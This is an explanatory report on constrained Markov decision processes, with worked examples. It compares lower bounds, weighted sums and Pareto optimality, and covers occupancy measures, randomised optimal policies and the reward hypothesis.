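# Constrained Markov decision processes for several objectives: lower bounds compared with Pareto optimality

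## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing actions over time when there are several objectives, each with its own numerical reward. The decision maker must maximize one reward while collecting at least a stated amount of the others. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives three examples: a government that wants to slow a virus and keep the economy productive; self-driving car software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort; and a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

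A constrained Markov decision process has two well-known alternatives. One is to multiply each reward by a weight and maximise the sum. The other is to compute every course of action that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, and let a person choose among them. All three approaches start from the same model, the Markov decision process.

### States, actions, policies and returns

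A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, which are the situations the decision maker can be in, and a set of actions. At each step the decision maker observes the current state and chooses an action, which produces a reward (a number) and a new state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov" in the name), so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects the future. Everything below assumes finitely many states and actions.

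*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* contains an example small enough to work out by hand. It has two states, left and right. In the left state, the decision maker can stay or move right. In the right state, the decision maker can only stay, so the move is permanent. Staying on the left yields a reward of 0, while the move and every later step on the right yield a reward of 1 each.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always move right" is a deterministic policy, because it puts all the probability on one action. "Toss a coin and move right on heads" is a randomised one. Rules can also depend on everything that has happened so far, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from this larger class. The larger class adds nothing for the problems here, for a reason explained below with the occupancy measure.

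The return of a policy is the total reward it collects in expectation. A process without an end could produce an infinite total, so the usual remedy is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. Writing Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at step t, the return under a reward function r is

V(r) = E[ r(S₀, A₀) + γ r(S₁, A₁) + γ² r(S₂, A₂) + … ]

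where E stands for the expected value. With γ = 0 only the first reward counts. With γ close to 1 the distant future counts nearly as much as the present, and problems get harder to solve: most algorithms need an effort that grows with 1/(1−γ), according to Grand-Clément. In the two-state example with γ = 1/3, moving right at once has a return of 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, which is 1.5, and staying on the left forever has a return of 0. Another common convention drops the discounting and takes the average reward per step over the long run.

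With only one reward function, there is always a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Many practical methods for MDPs rely on this standard theorem, but it does not hold when there are several reward functions.

### Several rewards and the constrained problem

Suppose the same process has n + 1 reward functions, r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. A policy's return vector lists its return under each of them. The two-state example has a second reward function r₁ that agrees with r₀ except on the move, which yields −1 instead of 1. With γ = 1/3, and starting on the left, "always move right" has the return vector (1.5, −0.5) and "always stay" has (0, 0). Moving right is better under r₀ and staying is better under r₁, so the model does not yet determine which policy to use.

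A CMDP settles it with thresholds. The problem is to find a policy that solves

maximise V(r₀) subject to V(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

The number θᵢ is the lower bound on objective i. A policy is feasible if its returns reach every lower bound, and the problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists. With n = 0 there are no bounds, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. The bounds apply to returns, which are expected values, so a feasible policy can fall short of θᵢ on a particular run if its average over runs is still at least θᵢ.

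A CMDP must also specify the probabilities of its starting states because, unlike in an unconstrained MDP, the best policy can depend on them. Take the two-state example with γ = 0 and require V(r₁) ≥ 0. If the process always starts on the left, moving right yields −1 under r₁, so the only feasible policy is to stay. If it starts on the left half the time, the r₁ reward from runs that start on the right offsets the loss, and "always move right" becomes feasible and optimal.

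### Costs, upper limits and where the model comes from

Much of the literature uses costs where the formula above uses rewards. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) uses the form found in most machine learning work, which maximises the return under one reward function while keeping the expected total of each cost Cᵢ at or below a limit dᵢ. Setting rᵢ = −Cᵢ and θᵢ = −dᵢ turns "cost at most dᵢ" into "return at least θᵢ", because negating a sum negates its expected value. The same sign change turns a cost to minimise into a reward to maximise.

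Requirements about how often something happens convert even more naturally between lower bounds and upper limits. In one task that Roy and colleagues study, a simulated agent must look at a marker 90% of the time. The share of time spent looking must therefore be at least 0.9, which is equivalent to requiring that the share spent not looking be at most 0.1.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) comes from operations research and engineering. In the standard reference, the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold on the others. In telecommunications, for example, a transmitter that always sends at the highest possible power has the best chance of getting each message through, and so the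 shortest delays, but power is limited. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe the problem of minimising delay costs, subject to constraints on average and peak power, as a CMDP. The version with rewards is at least as old as the one with costs. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), published in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, maximises the discounted return of one reward function under inequality constraints on others.

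Researchers in reinforcement learning later adopted the model. In this branch of machine learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error, usually without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. Roy and colleagues observe that the field used CMDPs almost exclusively for safety. Most of that work tries to satisfy the constraints throughout training, even while the program is still exploring. Roy and colleagues proposed using the bounds to specify what one wants, with video game characters as the test case. That use is closer to the subject of this report, though the mathematics is the same for both.

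### The occupancy measure

A policy consists of probabilities, which multiply over several steps. In the two-state example, moving right with probability ½ at each step therefore does not produce a return halfway between those of always moving and always staying. Grand-Clément points out that the return, as a function of the policy, generally lacks the shape that makes optimisation easy.

The way around this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends on each pair of state and action:

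ν(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

where P is the probability under that policy and the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Now take the definition of the return. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the expected reward at step t is the reward of each pair (s, a) times the probability of being at that pair at step t. Swap the order of the two sums, so that all the terms for one pair come together, and what multiplies r(s, a) is exactly the discounted time spent there:

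(1−γ) · V(r) = Σ ν(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure for every reward function with the same ν. The objectives differ only in their rewards.

For example, if the coin-tossing policy starts on the left with γ = 1/3, it spends 40% of discounted time on staying left, 40% on the move and 20% on the right. Under r₀ the weighted reward is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and dividing by 1−γ = 2/3 gives a return of 0.9. Under r₁ the weighted reward is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the return is −0.3. The return vector (0.9, −0.3) lies 60% of the way from (0, 0) to (1.5, −0.5), even though the policy moves with probability 50% at each step.

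Not every table of shares is the occupancy measure of some policy, since time spent in a state has to come from somewhere. For each state s,

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1−γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ ν(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′) from which the process might arrive. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side is the inflow, from the start and from other steps. These are linear equations, and together with the requirement that no share is negative they describe the set of occupancy measures completely. Given any solution, one recovers a policy by dividing ν(s, a) by the total time spent in s. In a state with no time at all, any choice of action will do.

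That recipe also shows why letting a rule depend on the past makes no new combination of returns possible. Such a rule has an occupancy measure, and the recipe turns that measure into a policy that depends only on the current state. The new policy has the same occupancy measure as the old rule, so all its returns are the same too.

The achievable set is the set of all return vectors that some policy attains, and its shape matters most for comparing bounds with Pareto optimality. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. If two policies have occupancy measures ν and ν′, and λ is between 0 and 1, the mixture λν + (1−λ)ν′ satisfies the same linear equations, so it is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so that policy's return vector is λ times the first return vector plus (1−λ)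 times the second.

A mixture policy shows the same fact more directly. It uses one toss of a weighted coin at the start to choose between two deterministic policies, then follows the chosen one from then on. Its return vector is the weighted average of the two policies' return vectors. In the two-state example, a 60% chance of "always move right" and a 40% chance of "always stay" gives (0.9, −0.3), the same vector as tossing a fair coin at every step.

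Grand-Clément proves the sharper statement that the achievable set is the convex hull of the return vectors of the deterministic policies. In two dimensions, one can plot a point for each deterministic policy and stretch a rubber band around them all. Randomised policies can achieve exactly the points on or inside the band. The result requires all the objectives to share the same transition probabilities, as they do in a CMDP. If each objective has its own transition probabilities, the set achieved by policies that look only at the current state may not be convex. The argument above also requires a common discount factor.

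The objective and the bounds are all linear in ν, so a CMDP is a linear programme, and reliable software for solving linear programmes has existed for decades. Solving a CMDP this way is practical as long as one can list the states and knows the transition probabilities. Larger problems need other methods, which a later section describes.

### Five actions, two objectives

The example used in the rest of this report has one state, five actions and two objectives, doing a task and being safe. Returns are averages per step. Because the state never changes, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action.

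| Action | Task | Safety | Among deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | Pareto optimal |
| B | 7 | 6 | Pareto optimal |
| C | 2 | 9 | Pareto optimal |
| D | 4 | 5.5 | B and E dominate it |
| E | 4.5 | 7.4 | Pareto optimal |

The last column uses a notion from economics. One policy Pareto dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of return vectors of all Pareto optimal policies. (Some papers, such as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), use the name for the policies themselves.) Action B beats D on both objectives, 7 against 4 and 6 against 5.5, so D is a poor choice whatever the relative importance of task and safety. No such comparison eliminates A, B, C or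 E, because for any two of them, one is better on task and the other is better on safety.

A policy is weakly Pareto optimal when no other policy does strictly better on every objective. For example, a sixth action with returns (10, 1) would be weakly Pareto optimal because no policy has a task return above 10. It would not be Pareto optimal, because action A dominates it with the same task return and a higher safety return.

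Pareto optimality depends on which policies are allowed. Choosing B half the time and C half the time gives a return vector of (4.5, 7.5), which equals E on task and is slightly better on safety, so E is no longer Pareto optimal if randomised policies are allowed. Roijers and colleagues discuss a simpler case, with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three are Pareto optimal if the decision maker must always choose the same action, but an even mixture of the first two gives (1.5, 1.5), which is better than the third on both objectives. In the five-action example, the Pareto front for randomised policies consists of two line segments, from A to B and from B to C, and E lies just below the second.

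The weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, replaces the return vector with a single number by multiplying each return by a fixed weight and adding the products. Roijers and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to add up to 1. They give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the return vector is the expected number of kilos of each and the weights are the prices. Applying the weights to the rewards instead of the returns gives the same total, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with one reward function, and all the standard methods work. With equal weights on task and safety, the five actions score 6 for A, 6.5 for B, 5.5 for C, 4.75 for D and 5.95 for E, so B is best. With weights of 0.7 on task and 0.3 on safety, A is best, at 7.6 against 6.7 for B.

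A CMDP for the same example might be to maximise the task return while keeping the safety return at 5 or above. Always choosing action A violates this constraint, because A's safety return is only 2. The other four actions are feasible, and the best of them is B, with a task return of 7. But B's safety return is 6, one more than necessary, so the policy can increase its task return by sometimes choosing A. If it chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, its safety return is 6 − 4p, which stays at 5 or above as long as p is at most 0.25. Its task return is 7 + 3p, which rises with p. So the best mixture of the two is 25% A and 75% B, with the return vector (7.75, 5).

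Mixing in the other actions cannot raise the task return above 7.75 if the safety return must be at least 5. Four times the task return plus three times the safety return is 46 for both A and B, 40.2 for E, 35 for C and 32.5 for D. For a randomised policy, this sum is a weighted average of those five numbers, so it cannot exceed 46. If the safety return is at least 5, three times the safety return is at least 15. That leaves at most 31 for four times the task return, so the task return is at most 7.75.

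The optimum is thus a randomised policy that uses one more action than a deterministic policy would. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, so a problem with one bound never requires more than one extra action.

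## What does it mean to meet lower bounds instead of maximising?

A CMDP maximises one return and only requires the others to meet lower bounds. We can also put a lower bound on every objective and maximise none of them. In the five-action example, we might require a task return of at least 4 and a safety return of at least 5, and accept any policy that achieves both.

### Three problems

Pure feasibility is the problem of finding a policy that meets a lower bound on every objective, or showing that no such policy exists. Constrained maximisation is the CMDP problem from the previous section. Finding the Pareto front requires no bounds, but the result is a set of return vectors, and someone still has to choose one.

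*Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) uses "multi-objective" to mean pure feasibility. In one example, a search engine has to order documents. Each document has an advertising value for the search engine and a value for the user, and each position on the page attracts a certain amount of attention. The problem is to find an ordering rule, possibly randomised, that gives the search engine and the user each at least a stated average value.

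Probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that verifies systems with random behaviour, has a separate name for each problem. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish achievability queries (pure feasibility), numerical queries (constrained maximisation) and Pareto queries. In their small example, the objectives are the probabilities of reaching two states, s₁ and s₃. The answer to the achievability query with lower bounds of 0.2 on s₁ and 0.7 on s₃ is yes, because some policy meets both. Raising the bound on s₁ to 0.4 changes the answer to no. The numerical query keeps the bound of 0.7 on s₃ and maximises the probability of reaching s₁, which gives 0.3. The answer to the Pareto query is a line segment joining the results of the two deterministic policies.

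Repeated feasibility tests can solve the maximisation problem. In this example, with the bound on s₃ kept at 0.7, a bound of 0.5 on s₁ is infeasible. The next test uses 0.25, which is feasible, and the one after that uses 0.375, which is not. Each test halves the gap between the highest feasible bound and the lowest infeasible one, and both approach 0.3. Gattami and colleagues suggest this method, as do Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*.

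Checking whether a policy can meet known lower bounds takes less computation than finding every possible trade-off exactly. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that checks whether any policy meets all the bounds, in time polynomial in the size of the model. No polynomial-time algorithm can list the whole Pareto front, because the paper also constructs models with n states and only two objectives whose fronts have a number of corners that grows faster than any power of n. An approximate front is a list of achievable vectors such that no policy beats all of them by more than a factor of 1 + ε, and it can be found in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

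Etessami and colleagues use more general objectives than the returns in this report. Each objective is the probability that a whole run has some property, such as "every request from client 1 eventually receives a response". A policy for such objectives may need to remember the past as well as randomise. For returns with a common discount factor, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, as the previous section explained.

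### What a bound implies about preferences

A weighted sum has a fixed exchange rate between objectives. With equal weights, one more unit of task return makes up for losing one unit of safety return, however low the safety return already is. With a lower bound on an objective, gains in other objectives can't make up for falling short of the bound, and exceeding the bound adds no value.

With bounds of 4 on task and 5 on safety, action A's task return of 10 is 6 more than necessary, but its safety return of 2 is too low. Action C misses the task bound. B, D and E meet both bounds, so they are equally good if feasibility is the only criterion. But B beats D on both objectives, and an algorithm that stops at the first feasible policy may well return D. A weighted sum with equal weights instead ranks A above D, and it could never choose D because B always scores higher.

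A bound also rules out policies that miss it only slightly. A policy that chooses A 25.25% of the time and B otherwise has a task return of about 7.76 and a safety return of 4.99. It fails the bounds because its safety return is 0.01 below 5, while D meets them with slightly more safety and barely half the task return. This makes sense if 5 is a legal limit, but much less if 5 was a rough guess.

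Some requirements take the form of bounds. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a communication network that guarantees each user a minimum bandwidth and a maximum share of lost data. They describe such requirements with a target set, the set of all acceptable return vectors. With a separate lower bound on each of two objectives, the target set is a quadrant with its corner at the bounds. Other shapes can allow a limited trade-off, such as tolerating a higher share of lost data when the user sends at a higher rate.

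Constrained maximisation removes only some of the indifference. More of the maximised objective is always better, but exceeding the bounds on the others still adds no value, so the best policy gives up any surplus that can be exchanged for a gain in the maximised objective, however small. In the previous section's CMDP, the optimum lowered safety from B's 6 to exactly 5 to raise the task return from 7 to 7.75. Somebody who thinks the lost unit of safety was worth more than 0.75 of task return should have set a higher bound.

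### Stopping at "enough"

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. According to Mannor and Shimkin's summary of his theory, real decision makers set an aspiration level in advance and accept an option that reaches it, and they rarely optimise. Simon thought this reasonable because people often lack the information or computing power to find the best option.

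In CMDPs too, the goal affects how much computation is needed. The algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues trains a policy on one weighted reward after another. To get as close as possible to bounds that may be infeasible, it must find a nearly optimal policy for each reward. If it only needs to find a policy that meets the bounds, each round of training can stop as soon as the policy's return passes a known level.

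The obvious objection is that stopping once the bounds are met wastes value. Choosing D over B gives up 3 units of task return and half a unit of safety for no gain. Anyone who cares about either objective beyond its bound should prefer B.

This is a good objection to pure feasibility, but it is much weaker against a CMDP, because one objective can still be maximised. If the goal is to maximise the task return with safety at 5 or above, D is no longer acceptable. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, use Simon's word "satisficing" for optimising a primary objective while the others meet acceptable thresholds. They apply it to language models, with helpfulness as the primary objective and a threshold on harmlessness. Unlike Simon's rule, this approach keeps searching after the thresholds are met. It also requires somebody to choose the primary objective.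 A later section explains when the result is Pareto optimal.

### Steering an average into a target set

Suppose the bounds in the five-action example are 7.5 on task and 5 on safety. None of the five actions meets both, but mixtures of A and B do when A's share is between one sixth and one quarter. An agent can meet the bounds without calculating these shares by keeping a running average of its reward vectors. Whenever the average is outside the target set, the agent finds the nearest point in the set and takes the action whose reward vector goes furthest in that direction.

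For lower bounds, the direction is simply the list of shortfalls. Each objective gets a weight equal to the amount by which its average misses the bound, and an objective that meets its bound gets a weight of zero. The next action is the one with the highest weighted sum. Starting with B, the first six steps are:

| Step | Action | Average task | Average safety | Task shortfall | Safety shortfall |
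|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 8.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 6.33 | 5.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 7.25 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | 7.2 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 7.67 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After step 1 only the task return is below its lower bound, so the next action is A, which is best for the task return. After step 4 both returns are below their bounds by the same amount, and equal weights favour B. The average oscillates, but step n counts for only 1/n of it, so the oscillations shrink and the distance from the target set approaches zero.

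The method works because some mixture of actions has an average result in the target set. Whichever direction the target set lies in, that mixture gets at least as far in that direction as the nearest acceptable point. A mixture can't get further than its best action, so that action also gets at least that far.

The idea comes from Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), which studies repeated games against an opponent where each round's payoff is a vector. A target set is approachable if the player can make the average payoff converge to it whatever the opponent does. Mannor and Shimkin extended this to processes with states, where the learner does not know the transition probabilities. Going furthest in a direction then means finding a good policy for a single weighted reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do. Their algorithm runs a separate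 learner for each of a finite number of directions and switches between them based on the average payoff so far.

They tested it on a simulated greenhouse, where the controller had to bring the average temperature and humidity into a target set under adversarial weather. No fixed rule based only on the current state could guarantee this. With only nine directions, the average reached the target set in all three plotted runs of 100,000 steps, then stayed mostly at its edge. Rules that depend on the running average are essential against an opponent, but a CMDP has no opponent, so a fixed randomised policy can reach any approachable target set.

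Steering can also maximise a reward. To do this, Mannor and Shimkin include a lower bound on the reward in the target set, and the algorithm estimates the highest bound it can reach. In a simulated queue, the reward was higher when fewer messages were waiting, and the controller had to keep its average service rate below a limit. The estimated maximum reward was 4.02 with a limit of 0.75 and 3.92 with a stricter limit of 0.65.

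Miryoosefi and colleagues developed a version for problems without an opponent. After each round of training, it adjusts the weights based on how the latest policy performed, and at the end it returns a mixture of all the policies found. If the bounds are feasible, the distance between the mixture's return vector and the target set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, apart from errors in training and measurement. The target set can be any convex set, so the method can handle requirements that are not bounds on single objectives.

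Miryoosefi and colleagues simulated a Mars rover that had to cross a small grid with at most a 0.2 probability of hitting a rock and a return of at least −0.17. One version also required the rover to spread its visits fairly evenly over part of the grid. After about 8,000 steps of experience, both versions met the safety limit, with returns similar to those of a method that maximised the return under the same limit. However, the researchers chose −0.17 because it was slightly below the maximising method's final return. A designer who had not already run one would have had to find a suitable bound some other way.

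### Averages and single cases

Mannor and Shimkin also describe a thermostat with a heater that always makes the room too warm and a cooler that always makes it too cold. By switching between them, the controller can bring the average temperature into the required range, even though the actual temperature is always outside it.

A lower bound in a CMDP prevents a gain on one objective from making up for a shortfall on another. But the bound applies to an expected value, so good episodes (complete runs of the process) can still make up for bad ones on the same objective. Suppose that 95 out of 100 episodes score +1 and the other 5 score −10. The mean is (95 − 50)/100 = 0.45, so the policy meets a lower bound of 0. It would still meet the bound if nine episodes in every 100 scored −10, because the mean would be 0.01.

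A policy can even meet every bound on average and miss one in every episode. With the same bounds of 4 on task and 5 on safety, suppose a policy tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to decide between always choosing A and always choosing C. Its average return vector is (6, 5.5), which meets both bounds. But every episode with A has a safety return of 2, and every episode with C has a task return of 2. Miryoosefi and colleagues' algorithm outputs mixtures of this kind, which pick one policy at random at the start and keep it for the whole episode.

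Tossing the coin at every step instead gives the same return vector, and in a long episode the averages will almost certainly be close to (6, 5.5). In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove this stronger kind of guarantee for an algorithm that keeps adjusting its weights while it acts. With probability one, the long-run average of each constrained reward over the actual run reaches its bound. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy exceeds every bound by a margin. Rewards can still fall below their bounds for a while, as long as better stretches eventually make up for it.

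Stricter requirements are possible, but each has a drawback. One is to apply the bound separately from every starting state, so that runs from an easy state can't make up for runs from a hard one. In the previous section's two-state example, always moving right was feasible only because half the runs started on the right. If the bound must also hold for runs that start on the left, the only feasible policy is to stay there, and the return under r₀ falls from 1 to 0.5.

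The bound can also apply at every time step. Gattami and colleagues mention 5G networks, where some applications need strict limits on delay at each step, not just in total. Bounding every step stops good steps from making up for bad ones and leaves fewer feasible policies. Each bound is still on an expected value, so good runs can make up for bad runs.

A bound on a probability limits bad episodes directly. For example, one could require that at most 1% of episodes score below 0, which the policy with five failures in 100 would violate. Such a bound adds little difficulty if the event is something like entering a forbidden state. Mannor and Shimkin suggest an extra reward component that is 1 when the temperature is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time spent outside. If the event depends on an episode's total score, the state has to include the score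 so far, which can make the model much larger. A bound on a probability also doesn't reflect severity, so an episode that scores −1,000 counts the same as one that scores −10.

A bound on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of episodes, takes severity into account. In the example with 95 successes and 5 failures, the worst 5% of episodes average −10 and the worst 10% average −4.5. Even the worst half averages −0.1, so the policy would fail a bound of 0 on any of these.

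The linear programme from the previous section no longer applies to a tail bound, because the tail can't be calculated from the occupancy measure alone. Tossing a coin once per episode and tossing it at every step give the same occupancy measure, but only the first produces episodes with a safety return of 2. The best policy may therefore need to remember how the episode has gone so far. Tails also take more data to estimate. In a sample of 100 episodes, the average of the worst 5% depends on only five of them.

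## Can a weighted sum of rewards express the same task?

If well-chosen weights could always replace lower bounds, every CMDP could be solved as an ordinary MDP, and there would be little reason to study CMDPs separately.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all our goals and purposes amount to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar signal is a single number at each step. Roijers and colleagues point out that people can still have several objectives under this hypothesis. It implies, however, that one can always convert a problem with several objectives into an ordinary MDP. To do so, one chooses a function that turns each return vector into a number, then finds a single reward function whose return equals that number for every policy and every starting state.

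*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives two readings. The hypothesis may be advice to researchers, who would progress fastest by concentrating on problems with one objective. Or it may be the narrower claim that one reward function is enough for any problem. CMDPs seem to contradict the narrower claim, but whether they do depends on what it means for a reward to express a task:

- The policy we want is among those that maximise the reward.
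- The policies we want are the only ones that maximise the reward.
- The reward ranks all policies, good and bad, in the order we want.

With the right weights, the best policies of the CMDP always maximise a weighted sum of the rewards. Unwanted policies often maximise it too, and the sum almost never ranks all policies in the right order.

### A best policy that has to randomise

In the two-state example, suppose the process starts on the left with probability β and on the right otherwise. As in the first section, take γ = 0 and require V(r₁) ≥ 0. Let p be the probability of staying when on the left. Moving yields 1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁, staying on the left yields 0 and a start on the right yields 1, so the returns are

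V(r₀) = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp

V(r₁) = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − 2β + βp.

The bound requires p, the probability of staying, to be at least (2β − 1)/β. Since V(r₀) falls as p rises, the best p is the smallest one allowed. This is 0 if β is at most ½, which means always moving, and (2β − 1)/β if β is larger.

With β = 0.75, the best policy stays with probability 2/3 and has a return of 0.5 under r₀. With β = 0.6, it stays with probability 1/3. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the best policy has to randomise and changes with β.

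Using only deterministic policies can greatly reduce the return. With β = 0.51, always moving misses the bound by just 0.02, so the only feasible deterministic policy is to always stay, which has a return of 0.49. A randomised policy that stays about 4% of the time meets the bound and has a return of 0.98.

If a weight λ on r₁ replaces the bound, then on the left, staying scores 0 and moving scores 1 − λ. When λ is below 1, the best policy is to always move, which misses the bound whenever β is above ½. When λ is above 1, the best policy is to always stay, which meets the bound but collects only half the return of the CMDP's best policy. When λ is exactly 1, every policy scores the same. The scores on the left don't depend on β, so no weight can produce a probability of 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other.

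By the theorem at the end of the first section, a CMDP with discounted returns and M bounds never requires more than M extra actions. Every state in which a policy randomises uses at least one extra action, so some optimal policy randomises in at most M states.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a task in which an agent moves between three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, it must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂, it can stay or return to R₀. The agent must spend as much time as possible in R₀ while spending at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂. Each region has a reward function that equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and returns are long-run averages.

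The bounds leave at most a third of the time for R₀, so the best policies spend exactly a third in each region. One of them chooses between the two available actions with equal probability at every step. More generally, for any q strictly between 0 and 1, the agent can go from R₀ to R₁ with probability q, stay in R₁ with probability 1 − q and stay in R₂ with probability q. But if q is 0 or 1, an agent that starts in R₀ never visits one of the other regions. So a policy that depends only on the current region has to randomise in all three, even though there are only two bounds. The limit of M randomised states does not apply to long-run averages here.

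A weighted sum gives the agent 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. These are all the cases:

| Weights | Policies with the highest weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Visit R₀ every other step | R₁ and R₂ share half the time, so at least one gets less than a third |
| Unequal, the larger above 1 | Stay in the region with the larger weight | The other region gets no time |
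| Equal, both above 1 | Settle in R₁ or R₂ and never leave | R₀ gets no time, and every run misses a bound |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Avoid the region with the lower weight | That region gets no time |
| Both equal to 1 | All policies | Every step scores 1 wherever the agent is |

When the weights are equal and above 1, the agent could toss a coin at the start to choose which region to settle in. On average over runs, it would spend half its time in R₁ and half in R₂, which meets both bounds. But it would spend no time in R₀, whereas under the best policies it spends a third of its time there.

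Calvo-Fullana and colleagues correctly conclude that no fixed combination of these rewards can ensure that the agent learns a suitable policy. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that no linear combination can induce the optimal policy. This is true only if "induce" means that the weights rule out worse policies, because with both weights at 1, every policy maximises the weighted sum, including the optimal one.

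Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no Markovian reward, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. A Markovian reward depends only on the current step. For example, no such reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If an optimal policy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both actions must be equally good there, since otherwise always taking the better one would improve the score. Always taking either action is then also optimal. In the monitoring problem, the best policies use every available action, so any Markovian reward that makes one of them optimal makes all policies optimal.

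### What the right weights determine

The same tie occurs in the five-action example, where the CMDP maximises the task return with a safety return of at least 5. Give the task return a weight of 1 and vary the weight on safety:

| Safety weight | Best actions | Task return | Safety return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | A | 10 | 2 |
| 0.75 | A, B and all their mixtures | 7 to 10 | 2 to 6 |
| Between 0.75 and 1.67 | B | 7 | 6 |
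| 1.67 (exactly 5/3) | B, C and all their mixtures | 2 to 7 | 6 to 9 |
| Above 1.67 | C | 2 | 9 |

At a safety weight of 0.75, A scores 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 and B scores 7 + 4.5 = 11.5. The CMDP's solution, 25% A and 75% B, has the return vector (7.75, 5) and also scores 11.5. Lowering the weight to 0.74 makes A the only maximiser, with a safety return of 2. Raising it to 0.76 makes B the only maximiser, with a safety return of 6. No weight makes a policy with a safety return of exactly 5 the only maximiser.

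The weight of 0.75 is an exchange rate. Switching from A to B gives up 3 units of task return for 4 units of safety return, or 0.75 units of task return per unit of safety return. This rate is the same for any bound between 2 and 6, so the weight alone doesn't determine the bound. With a bound of 3, for example, the CMDP's solution is 75% A and 25% B, but the right weight is still 0.75.

Still, the right weights always exist if a CMDP is feasible and has finitely many states and actions. To see why, consider the highest value that any policy achieves for

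V(r₀) + Σ λᵢ (V(rᵢ) − θᵢ), with no weight λᵢ below 0.

This value is at least as high as the best return in the CMDP, because a feasible policy has no negative terms in the sum. The right weights make this value as low as possible. It then equals the best return in the CMDP, because a linear programme has no gap between these two numbers. In the five-action example, the right weights give 11.5 − 0.75 × 5 = 7.75, which is the best task return.

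Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this to prove that every optimal policy of the CMDP maximises the weighted sum for the right weights. The converse is false, since always choosing A also maximises the sum but misses the bound. A maximiser solves the CMDP if it meets every bound and has no surplus on any objective with a positive weight. Checking this requires the bounds, so the weights alone are not enough to identify a solution.

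*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that finding the right weights and then solving the resulting MDP by any standard method may not solve the CMDP. A standard method may return a deterministic policy, and every deterministic policy may be worse than the CMDP's optimum. The post compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win, so only the uniform strategy is safe. The weights in a CMDP are like Bob's strategy. Always choosing A is among the best policies at a weight of 0.75, but it violates the bound, so an algorithm that adjusts the weights would raise the safety weight, and A would no longer be best. A later section describes algorithms that handle this problem.

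Sometimes there is no tie, and a weighted sum expresses the optimum as well as a bound does. With a safety bound of 6, for example, the CMDP's solution is always to choose B, and this policy is also the only maximiser of the weighted sum for any safety weight between 0.75 and 1.67.

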